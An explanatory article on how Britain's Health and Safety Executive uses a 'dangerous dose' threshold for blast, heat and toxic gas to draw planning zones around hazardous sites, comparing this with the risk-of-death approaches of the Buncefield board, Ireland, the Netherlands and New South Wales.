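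A pressure of 140 mbar is about a seventh of normal air pressure. On one side of a wall, it pushes with a force of about 1.4 tonnes on every square metre. Windows fail at much lower pressures. Engineers commonly expect about 1% of panes to break at 17 mbar and 90% at 62 mbar, so at 70 mbar a street would have hardly any window glass left. This makes 70 mbar seem a sensible level of concern for a hospital ward or a care home, where people can't easily move away from the windows.

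The harm at a given pressure therefore depends on the building. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority takes its figures for people indoors from the UK Chemical Industries Association, which has separate curves for hardened buildings, typical offices, ordinary houses and portable cabins. For planning zones, the Authority would always use the curve for houses. It has a different formula for people outdoors and warns against using it for people indoors, because the formula ignores building collapse and could seriously underestimate the risk.

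The regulators disagree even about people outdoors. The Irish formula gives a death rate of 1% at 168 mbar, 10% at 365 mbar and 50% at 942 mbar. At 500 mbar, it gives about 20%, whereas HSE's offshore guide estimates that about half of a group would die. The Irish formula gives about 0.5% at HSE's planning threshold of 140 mbar, and about one death per 4,500 people at 70 mbar. If those estimates are roughly right, nearly all the serious harm at HSE's thresholds comes from glass, falling masonry and other debris.

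The evidence is part of the difficulty. HSE's *Explosion Hazards Assessment* (2001) describes how HSE's analysts estimated the peak pressure that a vapour explosion near a store of liquefied petroleum gas would produce at a proposed development, then used wartime data to infer the chance of death. HSE therefore used the chance of death to decide how far blast zones should extend, even though it objected to the risk of death as a planning criterion.

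The wartime data have the advantage of being about people, but bombs and burning vapour clouds produce different blasts. The pressure from a bomb usually rises and falls within milliseconds, while a large vapour cloud can keep up a lower pressure for much longer. A wall that survives a brief load may collapse under a longer one with the same peak pressure. For toxic gas and heat, HSE combines intensity with exposure time, but for blast it uses only the peak pressure. This could overestimate or underestimate the harm, depending on how long the wartime blasts lasted compared with the accidental one.

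HSE's analysts also assumed that the blast travelled over empty ground. Buildings between the explosion and the development can weaken the blast, so the pressure estimate was probably too high. The 2001 study suggested that allowing for this shelter could free substantial areas of land for building.

The explosion at Buncefield four years later pushed policy the other way. HSE commissioned the consultancy Environmental Resources Management to review its advice on planning around similar depots, using the damage at Buncefield and other information on how blast affects people in buildings. According to HSE's *Revised land use planning arrangements around large scale petroleum depots*, both options the consultants proposed would have tightened restrictions.

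### Do the three thresholds stand for the same harm?

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board thought that regulators need a consistent measure of harm to compare the seriousness of different accidents, particularly those involving toxic and flammable substances. It concluded that the dangerous dose is not such a measure because it does not show differences in the number of deaths, which makes it hard to compare a chlorine store with a fuel depot, or two hazards on the same site.

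The Board was mainly concerned with what happens above the threshold, but the Irish formulas can be used to check the threshold itself. For people outdoors, they give about 1.3% deaths at HSE's 1,000 tdu for heat and 0.5% at 140 mbar for blast. Both are close enough to 1%, given the quality of the evidence. For chlorine, the figure rises from 0.04% for a five-minute exposure to 15% for an hour. The three thresholds therefore match fairly well for a toxic cloud that passes in about a quarter of an hour, but much less well for one that lingers.

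Some of the mismatch is deliberate. Using the most sensitive species should make the toxic thresholds cautious. HSE has no comparable rule for heat, for which the formula is based on accidents involving people. HSE also defines the death rate loosely. Its offshore guide describes the "1% lethality dose" as one that kills 1–5% of people, puts 50% in hospital and leaves the rest in severe distress.

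It also means 100 people in hospital. That number could fit the "substantial fraction" who need medical attention in the definition on HSE's toxicology page, but it seems high for the "some people" whose serious injuries need prolonged treatment. Neither document explains how the number of injured was chosen. The toxicologists count dead animals and assume that distress and serious injury occur in the proportions the definition describes. This is plausible for an irritant gas such as chlorine. It is less clearly plausible for carbon monoxide, because by the time the gas begins to kill, people are confused and collapsing, and some may never have felt severe distress. Injuries also vary when a blast breaks windows, since some people may get deep cuts while others nearby get none.

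The three thresholds thus correspond to roughly the same death rate, at least for short exposures, but HSE's way of setting them doesn't ensure that they correspond to the same amount of injury. This weakens HSE's first argument for the dangerous dose, which was that society cares about serious injury as well as death.

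## How does the threshold become planning advice?

HSE calculates how likely a typical resident is to receive a dangerous dose at each distance from a site and uses the results to divide the surrounding land into three zones. It answers most planning applications from a table with twelve cells, each containing either "advise against" or "do not advise against", so councils rarely see a dose in the advice.

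### From a storage permit to three zones

A site that keeps more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical needs hazardous substances consent, a permit that the local council usually grants after asking HSE's advice. HSE's analysts assume the site holds the largest quantity the consent allows, even if the tanks are half empty, because the operator could fill them at any time.

The analysts consider all the major accidents they can foresee and pick a representative set. Carter and colleagues wrote that picking the set takes judgement and experience. To estimate how far a dangerous dose would reach, the analysts use local weather records but generally treat the ground as flat. They assume that the typical resident spends all their time in or near their home, though not always indoors. HSE describes its assumptions as cautious but not pessimistic.

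Suppose that a chlorine plant can have three accidents. A small leak happens once in 1,000 years and can deliver a dangerous dose up to 200 metres away. A large leak happens once in 10,000 years and reaches 600 metres. The main tank bursts once in 100,000 years, and the gas reaches 2 kilometres. In each case there is a one-in-twenty chance that the wind carries the gas over a particular house. The resident's yearly risk depends on how many of the three accidents can reach the house:

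| Distance from plant | Accidents that reach the house | Risk of a dangerous dose | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 metres | All three | 55.5 cpm | Inner (above 10 cpm) |
| 400 metres | Large leak and tank burst | 5.5 cpm | Middle (1 to 10 cpm) |
| 1,000 metres | Tank burst only | 0.5 cpm | Outer (0.3 to 1 cpm) |

The inner zone around this plant would end at 200 metres, the middle zone at 600 metres and the outer zone at 2 kilometres. A real assessment includes more accidents and weather conditions, so the risk falls gradually instead of in three steps. The edge of the outer zone is the consultation distance, and beyond it planners don't have to ask HSE about ordinary development.

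### Who will use the building

HSE's advice depends on the zone and on the development's "sensitivity level", a score from 1 to 4 based on how many people will use the place, how vulnerable they are and how hard it would be to move them in an emergency. The table gives typical examples of each level, with HSE's advice for each zone.

| Level | Typical developments | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
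|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small workplaces, car parks, one or two homes | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 2 | 3 to 30 homes at no more than 40 per hectare, medium-sized shops, hotels with up to 100 beds | Advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 3 | More than 30 homes, denser housing, most schools and nurseries, prisons | Advise against | Advise against | Do not advise against |
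| 4 | Schools on more than 1.4 hectares, hospitals and care homes on more than 0.25 hectares, outdoor events for over 1,000 people | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against |

HSE gives a reason for each level. Workers are usually fit and easy to organise, whereas families at home are harder to direct. Children and frail people may be hurt more badly and are difficult to evacuate. A large office block moves up to Level 2 because many more people would face the risk without benefiting from it. A motorway is also Level 2, but a railway is only Level 1, partly because sometimes nobody is on the line.

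The table can also be read as a set of risk limits. HSE doesn't object to a Level 1 development, however high the risk. Its limits are 10 cpm for Level 2, 1 cpm for Level 3 and 0.3 cpm for Level 4. HSE therefore accepts ten times as much risk for a street of 25 houses as for a primary school or an estate of 60 houses. It gives extra weight to children, frail people and crowds, but it doesn't weight a death more heavily than a lesser injury once somebody has received a dangerous dose.

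The limits don't exactly match each person's risk, because the contours always show the risk to a house resident. A pupil who spends about a seventh of the year's hours at school has a lower risk there than someone living at the same spot.

### Houses and a school in the middle zone

Suppose a developer applies to build 28 houses, at 30 per hectare, and a small primary school in the middle zone. The houses are Level 2 and would get "do not advise against" on their own, but the school is Level 3 and gets "advise against". HSE advises against a whole application if any part of it gets "advise against", so it advises against both the houses and the school.

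If the developer drops the school, HSE has no objection. If the developer then adds three more houses, the total rises to 31, which makes the estate Level 3, and HSE advises against it again. HSE asks planners to watch for developers who split a large scheme into several small applications to stay below such limits, because its online tool can't account for a site's history.

In the outer zone, HSE would accept both the houses and the school, as long as the school's site was no larger than 1.4 hectares. According to a letter of objection published by Halebank Parish Council, HSE changed its advice on an application in Halton, Cheshire, to "do not advise against" after the developer cut the area reserved for a school to under 1.4 hectares. Site area is only a rough guide to the number of children, since a building with an extra storey can fit the same number of classrooms on a smaller plot.

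If a development crosses a zone boundary, HSE normally applies the stricter zone unless the part inside that zone is less than 10% of the site or contains only gardens, roads, parking and open space. If a development lies in the zones of two hazardous sites, HSE uses the stricter zone but doesn't add the risks together. For example, HSE would place a house exposed to 6 cpm from each of two chemical works in the middle zone, even though its total risk of 12 cpm is above the inner-zone limit.

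### The scaled risk integral

In 2001, Carter and colleagues described how HSE handled cases that its zones did not settle, including many in the middle zone. HSE's analysts calculated a "scaled risk integral" (SRI), which combined the number of people, their vulnerability, how closely packed they were, the level of risk and the hours they would be present. HSE considered the risk significant at a score of 2,500 or more.

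The score comes from the FN curve. Carter and colleagues defined the underlying risk integral by multiplying each number of victims by the frequency of accidents with at least that many, then adding up the results. If any accident that reaches a small estate harms all n residents at once, the frequency is the same for every number from 1 to n. The sum is then the risk multiplied by 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to n, which equals n(n + 1)/2. Dividing by the area of the site gives:

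SRI = R × T × n(n + 1) / 2A

Here R is the individual risk in cpm, T is the share of time that people are present, and A is the area in hectares.

Carter and colleagues gave a score of approximately 2,500 for 30 houses on 1.2 hectares at 1 cpm. With 2.5 people in each house, the estate has 75 residents. The numbers from 1 to 75 add up to 2,850, and with T set at 1, dividing by 1.2 gives a score of 2,375. With 77 residents, the score would be almost exactly 2,500.

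Doubling the number of residents on the same land roughly quadruples the score, which gives large accidents more weight than an ordinary count of victims would. If the site also doubles in size, the score only doubles.

HSE adjusted the number of people before using the formula. It multiplied children, elderly people and other sensitive groups by 2 and divided workers by 4. The score rises nearly with the square of the number, so doubling the number nearly quadruples the score. On the same 1.2 hectares at 1 cpm, 75 children present all the time would score about 9,400, nearly four times as much as 75 ordinary residents. For 75 workers the score would be about 150. Allowing for the hours when a school is empty would cut the children's score to about 1,300, less than the residents' score.

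The definition of the integral also mixes two kinds of harm. Carter and colleagues described the integral in terms of deaths, but the individual risk in their example is the chance of receiving a dangerous dose or worse. The SRI therefore counts everyone who receives at least a dangerous dose as one full casualty, although only about 1% of people exposed to exactly that dose would die.

HSE turned its method into fixed rules in 2002, and its current account of them doesn't mention the SRI. The 30-house limit matches the published example, but the rules are much coarser than the formula. An estate of 30 houses on 0.75 hectares, just outside the inner zone, has a risk of almost 10 cpm and an SRI of about 38,000. In 2001 HSE regarded housing with an SRI above 35,000 as automatically incompatible with a hazardous site, yet the current table gives this estate "do not advise against". HSE would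 advise against 31 houses spread over 10 hectares at 1.1 cpm, although their SRI would be only about 330. The table is quick to use, and a developer can work out the answer before buying the land, but the same development gets the same advice at 1.1 cpm as at 9.9 cpm.

HSE may still use the SRI in difficult cases. An inspector's report on a proposed housing development in Runcorn, which the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (2026) published with its decision, lists the SRI among its abbreviations. The formula was therefore probably part of the evidence, most likely as a measure of societal risk.

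### When a council disagrees

Runcorn has a large chemical complex, and Halton Borough Council has disagreed with HSE about nearby development for more than a decade. According to council minutes, The Heath School, a local secondary school, applied in 2013 to build new premises for 1,650 pupils. HSE advised against the plan because the school was close to the INEOS chemical works and a chlorine release could reach it.

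The school already stood near the works, but that makes little difference under HSE's rules. HSE can relax its advice for an extension that adds no more than 10% to the number of people at a site. It doesn't count demolishing and replacing a large building as an extension, because the owner could rebuild further from the hazard. However, if nobody finds another site, refusing permission leaves the pupils in the old buildings with much the same risk.

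The council's planning committee approved the school against HSE's advice. HSE then asked the government minister responsible for planning to take over the decision. This led to plans for a public inquiry, but the applicant withdrew the application after talks between HSE, the school and the Education Funding Agency.

In 2016 the council considered a new scheme to rebuild the school in phases, and HSE again advised against it. A resident told the committee that the scheme would bring more pupils and so more risk, although his main complaint was about the position of the buildings. The committee approved the scheme on condition that the minister did not take over the decision. HSE had 21 days to decide whether to ask the minister to do so.

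The council used a different definition of harm. Its policy limits the risk of death to 10 cpm and normally permits development below that level. HSE's 10 cpm contour shows the risk of a dangerous dose, which most people exposed at the threshold would survive. The council's line is therefore closer to the plant than HSE's, and a site between the two can be acceptable to the council even though it is in HSE's strictest zone.

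Heath Park, a business park near the same complex, was in that position when its owner applied to build up to 545 homes there. The council supported the scheme and HSE opposed it. The minister took over the decision and refused permission in March 2026, after an inquiry that heard most of the safety evidence in private for national security reasons.

After the inquiry, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government agreed with the inspector that the zones on HSE's map were "discredited". The zones came from two gas-dispersion models that HSE itself no longer considered scientifically credible. HSE was replacing those models with a newer one, DRIFT 3, which would have made the zones larger. All three models assume flat or evenly sloping ground, but steep slopes separate the complex from Heath Park, which stands well above it.

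The developer had used computational fluid dynamics, a more detailed kind of model. It can include hills and buildings because it divides the landscape into thousands or millions of cells and calculates how air and gas move in each. However, according to HSE, the developer modelled only two accident scenarios in two kinds of weather and did not supply the tests needed to show that the model was reliable. HSE had also been unable to reproduce the results of earlier tests that the same modeller supplied for The Heath School in 2014. The developer accepted the criticisms of the earlier tests but said it had since dealt with them.

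The two sides also disagreed about how much gas to assume. The developer said the complex now posed much less danger than when HSE drew its zones. HSE used the quantities in the consents. It cited an earlier case at Thornton, where the inspector had done the same even though the equipment had been gone for 14 years. The minister noted that the complex held less than before, but that the council had not changed or revoked the consents. HSE's rule protects future residents if an operator refills its tanks, but it can keep land out of use because of chemicals no longer stored there.

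The minister concluded that there was no reliable baseline for the risk at Heath Park, but he still refused permission because the developer had not shown that the risk of death and serious injury to future residents would be insignificant. Societal risk also counted against the scheme, though he agreed that it did not rule out development on its own. The homes would score about 40,000 on the SRI formula at a risk of only 1 cpm, assuming 2.5 people in each home and including the whole 23-hectare site. That is sixteen times the level HSE had called significant.

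HSE's advice therefore prevailed even though the inquiry did not accept its map. The minister decided the case by placing the burden of proof on the developer.

### The explosion missing from Buncefield's zones

Both sides at Heath Park were arguing about accidents they had thought of, but HSE's zones for the Buncefield fuel depot did not account for the kind of accident that eventually happened there.

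HSE had based the three zones on a pool of burning petrol, with boundaries at 120, 135 and 185 metres. Radiated heat weakens quickly with distance, so the outer boundary was only 65 metres beyond the inner one. People near a pool fire also usually have some time to get away.

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the depot. A large cloud of vapour spread beyond the site and exploded just after six, giving people nearby no time to escape. The explosion injured 43 people and damaged buildings well beyond 185 metres. Nobody died, largely because the neighbouring offices, which would have been occupied on a weekday morning, were almost empty.

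HSE already had a dangerous dose for blast, but it did not affect the zones because the analysts had not included a vapour explosion in their list of accidents. Counting only deaths, or counting each injury as a fraction of a death, would not have changed this, because those methods also cover only the accidents on the list.

After the explosion, HSE added a "development proximity zone" around large petrol depots of this kind. It extends 150 metres from the edge of the bunds, the walls built around storage tanks to contain spilled fuel. HSE does not object to a small workplace or a pair of houses in an ordinary inner zone. In the new zone, planners can't use the online tool and must send each application that requires consultation directly to HSE.

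The new zone deals with an accident that has already happened, at the kind of depot where it happened, so it doesn't address accidents that analysts have overlooked at other kinds of site. If the analysts at the invented chlorine plant had overlooked the tank burst, their map would show no risk beyond 600 metres, and a council could approve a hospital there without having to ask HSE.

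## How much does a single threshold hide about deaths?

HSE's zones can also mislead planners about the accidents that analysts included. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board pointed out in 2008 that two events can look equally serious when HSE measures them by dangerous dose, yet kill very different numbers of people.

Suppose a large fire and a release of sulphur dioxide would each give a dangerous dose or worse to 1,000 people, spread evenly over open ground. If the two accidents are equally likely, HSE's zones treat them alike. An analyst can estimate the deaths with a shortcut that HSE offers for safety reports, in which operators of the larger sites describe their possible accidents. It counts everyone who receives at least the SLOD as dead, and everyone between the SLOT and the SLOD as injured. Some people above the SLOD will survive, but roughly the same number below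 it should die.

Heat from a fire weakens roughly with the square of the distance. The dose therefore reaches HSE's SLOD for heat, 1,800 tdu, at about 80% of the distance to the edge of the dangerous-dose area. A circle with 80% of the radius has 64% of the area, so the fire kills about 640 people and injures 360.

For sulphur dioxide, the SLOD is 16 times the SLOT. If the toxic load falls to an eighth each time the distance doubles, people receive the SLOD only within the first 40% of the cloud's reach. About 160 people die and 840 are injured. Real clouds are less regular and people take cover, but most of the fourfold difference in deaths comes from HSE's figures for the two hazards.

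HSE therefore already has a way to estimate deaths, and it requires operators to estimate them in their safety reports, but it doesn't use these estimates to draw planning zones.

### The Board's case for counting deaths

The Board thought HSE was probably the only regulator that used a dangerous dose. Most other organisations and countries used the risk of death, as did HSE's own general guidance on tolerable risk. The Board called the threshold "entirely sensible in its time" but recommended that HSE replace it everywhere with the individual risk of death.

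The Board's guiding principle was that planners should get similar advice about sites that pose similar risks. It argued that many of the people who receive "a dangerous dose or worse" at a fuel depot receive more than a dangerous dose, and are more likely to die than to suffer a lesser injury. At a toxic site, more of them survive. The 10 cpm contour around a depot may therefore mark a much higher chance of death than the 10 cpm contour around a chlorine works, although HSE gives the same advice about a house on either contour.

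The Board also complained that HSE couldn't add up the risks at a large oil refinery, because it assessed some parts by yearly risk and others by how far the worst fire would reach. Changing the definition of harm wouldn't solve this, because nobody has calculated a likelihood for the worst fire. With that likelihood, HSE could add up chances of a dangerous dose as easily as chances of death, though the total still wouldn't show how many people would die.

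HSE can't directly compare a count of dangerous doses with its limit for mass accidents, which is 50 deaths. In the invented examples, 50 deaths correspond to about 80 people receiving a dangerous dose from the fire, but about 320 from the sulphur dioxide. The Board goes too far, though, when it says HSE could not bring societal risk into planning at all while it kept the dangerous dose, because the limit is expressed in deaths. The Board's explanation of societal risk refers to the number of people who suffer "a specified level of harm", which need not be death, and HSE's scaled risk integral had combined dangerous doses with population for years.

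When the Board reprinted HSE's 1989 reasoning, it remarked that many of the considerations in favour of the threshold had since been overcome, but it did not go through them one by one. The clearest example is cost, since better software had made full risk calculations much cheaper. But in 2008 society still cared about serious injury and people still differed in vulnerability, so the Board's case has to rest on the value of comparing deaths, not on HSE's reasons no longer applying.

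### Deaths at twice the dangerous dose

How much the threshold hides depends on how steeply the death rate climbs above it. HSE's toxicity table has two points on that curve for most substances, the SLOT at about 1% deaths and the SLOD at 50%. An analyst can draw a probit line through the two points and read off the death rate at any other dose:

Probit = 2.67 + 2.33 × ln(dose ÷ SLOT) ÷ ln(SLOD ÷ SLOT)

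For chlorine, the SLOD is 4.48 times the SLOT. The natural logarithm of 4.48 is 1.50 and that of 2 is 0.69, so the probit at twice the SLOT is 2.67 + 2.33 × 0.69 ÷ 1.50, or about 3.75. This corresponds to about 11% deaths.

The table repeats this for other hazards. "Twice the dose" means twice the toxic load or thermal dose, which a person would receive by staying twice as long in the same conditions. "Twice the intensity" means twice the gas concentration or heat flux for the same time.

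| Hazard | SLOD ÷ SLOT | Deaths at twice the dose | Deaths at twice the intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 16 | 4% | 12% |
| Chlorine | 4.5 | 11% | 43% |
| Ammonia | 2.7 | 24% | 81% |
| Heat | 1.8 | 66% | 91% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 1.75 | 71% | 71% |
| Nitric oxide | 1.16 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

By this estimate, twice the dangerous dose would kill about 40 of 1,000 people exposed to sulphur dioxide and about 710 of 1,000 exposed to hydrogen fluoride. HSE's planning method counts 1,000 people in both cases.

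These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because the steepness of the line is often assumed. For more than half of the substances in HSE's table, the SLOD is four times the SLOT, allowing for rounding, which is the ratio produced by HSE's default of dividing by four. The calculation therefore gives 12% deaths at twice the dose for every such substance with an n of 1, whatever its real behaviour. For sulphur dioxide, which has an n of 2, the same default turns a fourfold gap in concentration into a sixteenfold gap in toxic load, so the low figure of 4% is probably due as much to the default as to the gas's actual toxicity.

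Draft guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) provides a check, since most of its formulas come from the Dutch public health institute and not from HSE. In each formula, the product of two constants determines how steeply deaths rise with concentration. That product is almost exactly 2 for 15 of the 16 gases listed, so the Dutch toxicologists almost certainly assumed one standard steepness. With that steepness, doubling a concentration that kills 1% of people raises the death rate to about 17%, whether the gas is chlorine, ammonia or hydrogen fluoride.

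Nitric oxide is the exception. Its formula gives 1% deaths at HSE's SLOT and 50% at its SLOD, so someone evidently fitted the same kind of line through those two figures. A regulator that switched to counting deaths would still depend on HSE's threshold for that gas, and on a curve so steep that a 16% increase in dose raises deaths from 1% to 50%.

The large differences between gases in HSE's table are therefore doubtful, but the difference between gas and heat is better supported. Under the Irish heat formula, doubling a heat flux that kills 1% of people raises the death rate to about half, compared with 17% for a typical gas. HSE's figures for chlorine and sulphur dioxide are consistent with this difference, which supports the Board's claim that the "or worse" part matters more at a fuel depot.

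### Turning one risk into the other

Taking 1% of the risk of a dangerous dose gives the risk of death only if everyone inside the contour receives exactly the threshold dose. Most receive more, so this calculation understates the risk of death.

For more on how it works out the SLOD, HSE refers readers to a 1996 paper by Franks, Harper and Bilo, *The relationship between risk of death and risk of dangerous dose for toxic substances*. No single ratio can describe that relationship, even for one gas at one site. The invented chlorine plant, with its small leak, large leak and tank burst, makes this easy to see. Suppose again that the toxic load falls to an eighth each time the distance doubles, and that everyone is outdoors. Using the chlorine line from the previous calculation, the two risks compare as follows:

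| Distance from plant | Risk of a dangerous dose | Risk of death | Share of those exposed who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 metres | 55.5 cpm | 13.6 cpm | 25% |
| 400 metres | 5.5 cpm | 2.2 cpm | 39% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.5 cpm | 0.4 cpm | 82% |
| 1,900 metres | 0.5 cpm | 0.01 cpm | 2% |

The last two rows are the most awkward for HSE. Both places are in the outer zone and have the same risk of a dangerous dose, because only the tank burst reaches them. The gas would kill about four people in five at 1,000 metres and about one in fifty at 1,900 metres, close to the edge of its reach. HSE would give the same advice about a hospital at either place, although the risk of death differs by a factor of more than 40.

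The share who die doesn't fall steadily with distance. At 150 metres, most of the risk comes from the small leak, which is frequent but barely strong enough to do serious harm there. At 1,000 metres, the small leak no longer matters, and the only remaining accident would kill most people. A real plant has many more possible accidents, which would smooth out these jumps, but the share would still depend on which accidents contribute most of the risk at each spot.

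To calculate the risk of death, an analyst has to go back to the individual accidents, work out the dose each one delivers and apply a death rate to that dose, because the risk cannot be calculated from the finished contour.

### Two kinds of map for Buncefield

DNV modelled the western part of the Buncefield depot as it was before the explosion, to show the Board what planning by risk of death might look like. The model included pool fires, flash fires and vapour cloud explosions. DNV based the blast on the damage seen in 2005, with a maximum pressure of 350 mbar.

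DNV then drew several maps of the same site. Two showed how often blast pressure would exceed 70 mbar and 140 mbar, HSE's two dangerous doses. A third showed the yearly chance of death for someone always inside a typical brick building.

DNV's results suggest that the 0.1 cpm line for death lies outside the 0.1 cpm line for a dangerous dose (140 mbar), although one would expect it to lie inside because some people survive a dangerous dose. The line for death came out close to the consultation distance HSE adopted after the explosion, whereas the 140 mbar line would have given a smaller distance.

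There are two likely reasons. The blast maps left out flash fires, which the map of deaths included. People in houses may also die at pressures below 140 mbar; a damage table in the Health and Safety Authority's draft lists houses as partly demolished at about 80 mbar. If they do, HSE's blast threshold may miss some deaths as well as failing to distinguish among them.

In DNV's model, pool fires, which HSE had used to set its original zones, did not reach a fatal level at any of the buildings. The large explosions that mattered came from overfilled and ruptured tanks. The model's FN curve was fairly flat up to about 200 deaths and then dropped quickly, so an accident that killed 200 people was not much rarer than one that killed a few. The Northgate office building contributed more to the societal risk than any other place. A council could use that information, which a 140 mbar contour wouldn't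 provide, to decide which building to strengthen or move.

The figures were rough. DNV had to assume how often tanks overflow, how likely the vapour is to ignite and how strong the blast would be, and it expected other analysts to get different results. It also left out the further fires and tank failures that an explosion can cause, as happened in 2005.

When DNV applied the official Dutch method to the same depot, the contours for death shrank to well inside HSE's consultation distance. Both maps used the same definition of harm, so counting deaths was not enough to make the results comparable. The Board's consultants accepted that the same plant could get different risk figures in different European countries even if every country counted deaths.

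### Planning by deaths in the Netherlands and Ireland

The Dutch dealt with the disagreement among experts by making everyone use the same computer program. As the Board described the system in 2008, site operators calculated the risk of death and the authorities compared it with two limits, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per year (10 and 1 cpm). New houses and other vulnerable buildings were not allowed where the risk exceeded 1 cpm. These limits were legally binding, whereas HSE only gives advice.

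The Dutch also had a line for societal risk, under which an accident ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times as rare. No part of a site's FN curve was allowed to cross it. This caused problems, so the government turned the line into a guide. Local authorities, fire brigades and others could agree to a development that crossed it if they recorded their reasons. Many people also found the FN curve hard to understand, so consultants developed coloured maps to replace it, with orange for areas where societal risk was already high and green for areas where there was room to build.

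Ireland's system looks more like Britain's. The Health and Safety Authority has three zones, four sensitivity levels and a table of advice that it modelled on HSE's. But its lines, at 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm, show the chance of death for a permanent resident who is indoors 90% of the time. New hazardous sites would face stricter limits of 1 cpm for members of the public and 5 cpm for people at nearby workplaces.

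These details come from a draft, Version 3, which the Authority put out for consultation in March 2026 and which would replace Version 2, published in February 2023. HSA's *Public Consultation*, a cover note listing the proposed changes, doesn't mention any to the level of the three lines, so the risk of death is evidently already an established basis for Irish planning.

Under the Irish limits, and with the same assumptions as before, the invented chlorine plant's inner zone would end at about 160 metres, its middle zone at 480 and its outer zone at 1,450, compared with 200, 600 and 2,000 metres under HSE's limits. The Irish outer zone would cover about half as much land, even though its limit of 0.1 cpm looks three times as strict as HSE's 0.3 cpm. If HSE switched to the risk of death and kept its limit at 0.3 cpm, its outer zone would end at about 1,150 metres and cover only a third of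 its present area. A regulator that changes its definition of harm therefore has to reconsider its risk limits too, or it will relax its policy without meaning to.

Counting deaths also lets the Irish authority combine many accidents into one figure, the "expectation value", which multiplies an accident's frequency, in chances per million per year, by the number of people killed. An accident that kills 120 people once in a million years scores 120, as does one that kills 12 people once in 100,000 years. HSE's limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years scores 200 × 50, or 10,000. The Irish draft uses the same figure as its upper limit, above which the authority would always advise against a development. Between 100 and 10,000, the operator or developer would have to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

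The figure is easy to add up, but unlike the old Dutch line, it gives no extra weight to large disasters. The Irish authority asks for a full FN curve in the more serious cases.

Ireland's contours will also move when the toxicology changes. The draft replaces the formula for chlorine and revises other toxic formulas to follow the Dutch institute's latest work. A change to leak frequencies may move the contours more. According to HSA, the draft raises the assumed frequency of one kind of leak from some large tanks tenfold, which raises the calculated frequency of the resulting fires and explosions by the same factor.

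### What a limit on deaths leaves out

The Board acknowledged that the risk of death "does not accommodate serious injury". In the opening example, the fire killed four times as many people as the sulphur dioxide, but the gas injured more than twice as many as the fire. A limit on deaths would make the gas look like much the smaller problem and hide its extra injuries. A limit on injuries would make the fire look like the smaller problem. The dangerous dose makes the two accidents equal, which hides the extra deaths in the fire.

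Likewise, a hospital 1,900 metres from the invented chlorine plant would be outside all three Irish zones, because its patients' calculated risk of death is only 0.01 cpm. They would still have a 0.5 cpm chance of being caught in a cloud that caused everyone severe distress and left some needing emergency treatment. The calculated risk of death is also based on the death rate for an ordinary population rather than for hospital patients.

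Nobody died at Buncefield, but a limit on the risk of death would still have applied to the depot because such a limit depends on what could happen. DNV's forecast for the depot included explosions that would kill more than 200 people. However, a limit on deaths would not have addressed the damage to homes and businesses. The Board proposed widening the definition of harm across the planning system to include damage to property, livelihoods and the environment, while asking HSE to consider only death when assessing harm to people.

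The Irish draft partly fills one of these gaps. Where the Authority thinks it necessary, it can map the heat and blast levels that damage buildings and give planners these maps alongside the risk of death. The draft has no comparable maps for injury.

HSE still uses the dangerous dose, eighteen years after the Board's recommendation. Besides HSE's point about serious injury, the calculations above suggest another argument for keeping it, which is that analysts need less information to use it. They can find the risk of a dangerous dose from one point on the curve that relates dose to deaths, but to find the risk of death they need the whole curve, and toxicologists often have to assume its steepness.

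At 1,000 metres from the invented plant, for instance, replacing HSE's steepness for chlorine with the standard Dutch one halves the risk of death from 0.4 to 0.2 cpm but leaves the risk of a dangerous dose at 0.5 cpm. However, the threshold is steadier because it doesn't measure how many people die, so this is an advantage only for someone who doesn't need to know that.

Mapping the risk of death also faces practical obstacles. In 2008, about 650 British sites handling flammable materials had zones based on the reach of a single fire or explosion, and HSE would have to recalculate all those zones first. The Board thought the industry could make the change within five years. It also noted that earlier proposals to reform the system had stalled, which it put down partly to a shortage of resources and competing priorities in government.

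## Can injury have its own limit instead of a weight?

A limit on deaths leaves out injuries, and one based on the dangerous dose counts them together with deaths. A regulator can avoid both problems by setting a separate limit for each grade of harm, without deciding what fraction of a death an injury is worth. HSE does a simple version of this in safety reports, and authorities in Australia, France and the Netherlands use several limits to control building near hazardous sites.

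### Counting the dead and injured with two contours

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations require operators to report how far each possible accident would reach and how many people it would harm. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* explains that the same accident at two identical plants would reach equally far but do more harm at the one with more neighbours. HSE wants clear figures partly because it has to judge whether an operator has spent enough on safety.

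HSE's shortcut for this counts everyone inside the SLOD contour as a death and everyone between the SLOD and SLOT contours as an injury. It relies on the survivors inside the SLOD contour offsetting the deaths outside it. HSE intends the shortcut for an evenly distributed population, but even then the two don't cancel exactly, because a band of land just outside the contour is larger than an equally wide band just inside it and so holds more people. For the fire in the earlier example, the shortcut gives about 640 deaths, while applying a death rate at every distance gives about 650. For the sulphur dioxide release, the figures are about 160 and 210. The error is larger for the gas because its death rate falls more slowly with distance.

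The shortcut can give a badly wrong death count when people live in clusters. Suppose the only people near a chlorine works live in a village of 300. The shortcut gives 300 deaths if the toxic load in the village is 10% above the SLOD and none if it is 10% below. The probit line for chlorine gives about 170 deaths at the higher load and 130 at the lower one. An operator in this position should apply a death rate to the village instead of relying on the contour.

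The injury count is probably too low, since a dose below the SLOT can still hurt people. HSE describes the SLOT contour only as a pragmatic limit for injuries. The count also doesn't set a maximum acceptable number of injuries.

### Yearly limits on injury in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales does limit injury. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 4* (2011) updates criteria that date from 1990. It limits the yearly risk of death to 0.5 cpm at hospitals and schools, 1 cpm at homes, 5 cpm at offices and shops, and 10 cpm at sports grounds. It also has four limits on lesser harm at homes and sensitive places such as schools:

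| Exposure | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|
| Heat of 4.7 kW/m² | 50 cpm |
| Blast of 7 kPa (70 mbar) | 50 cpm |
| Toxic gas that would seriously injure sensitive people after a fairly short time | 10 cpm |
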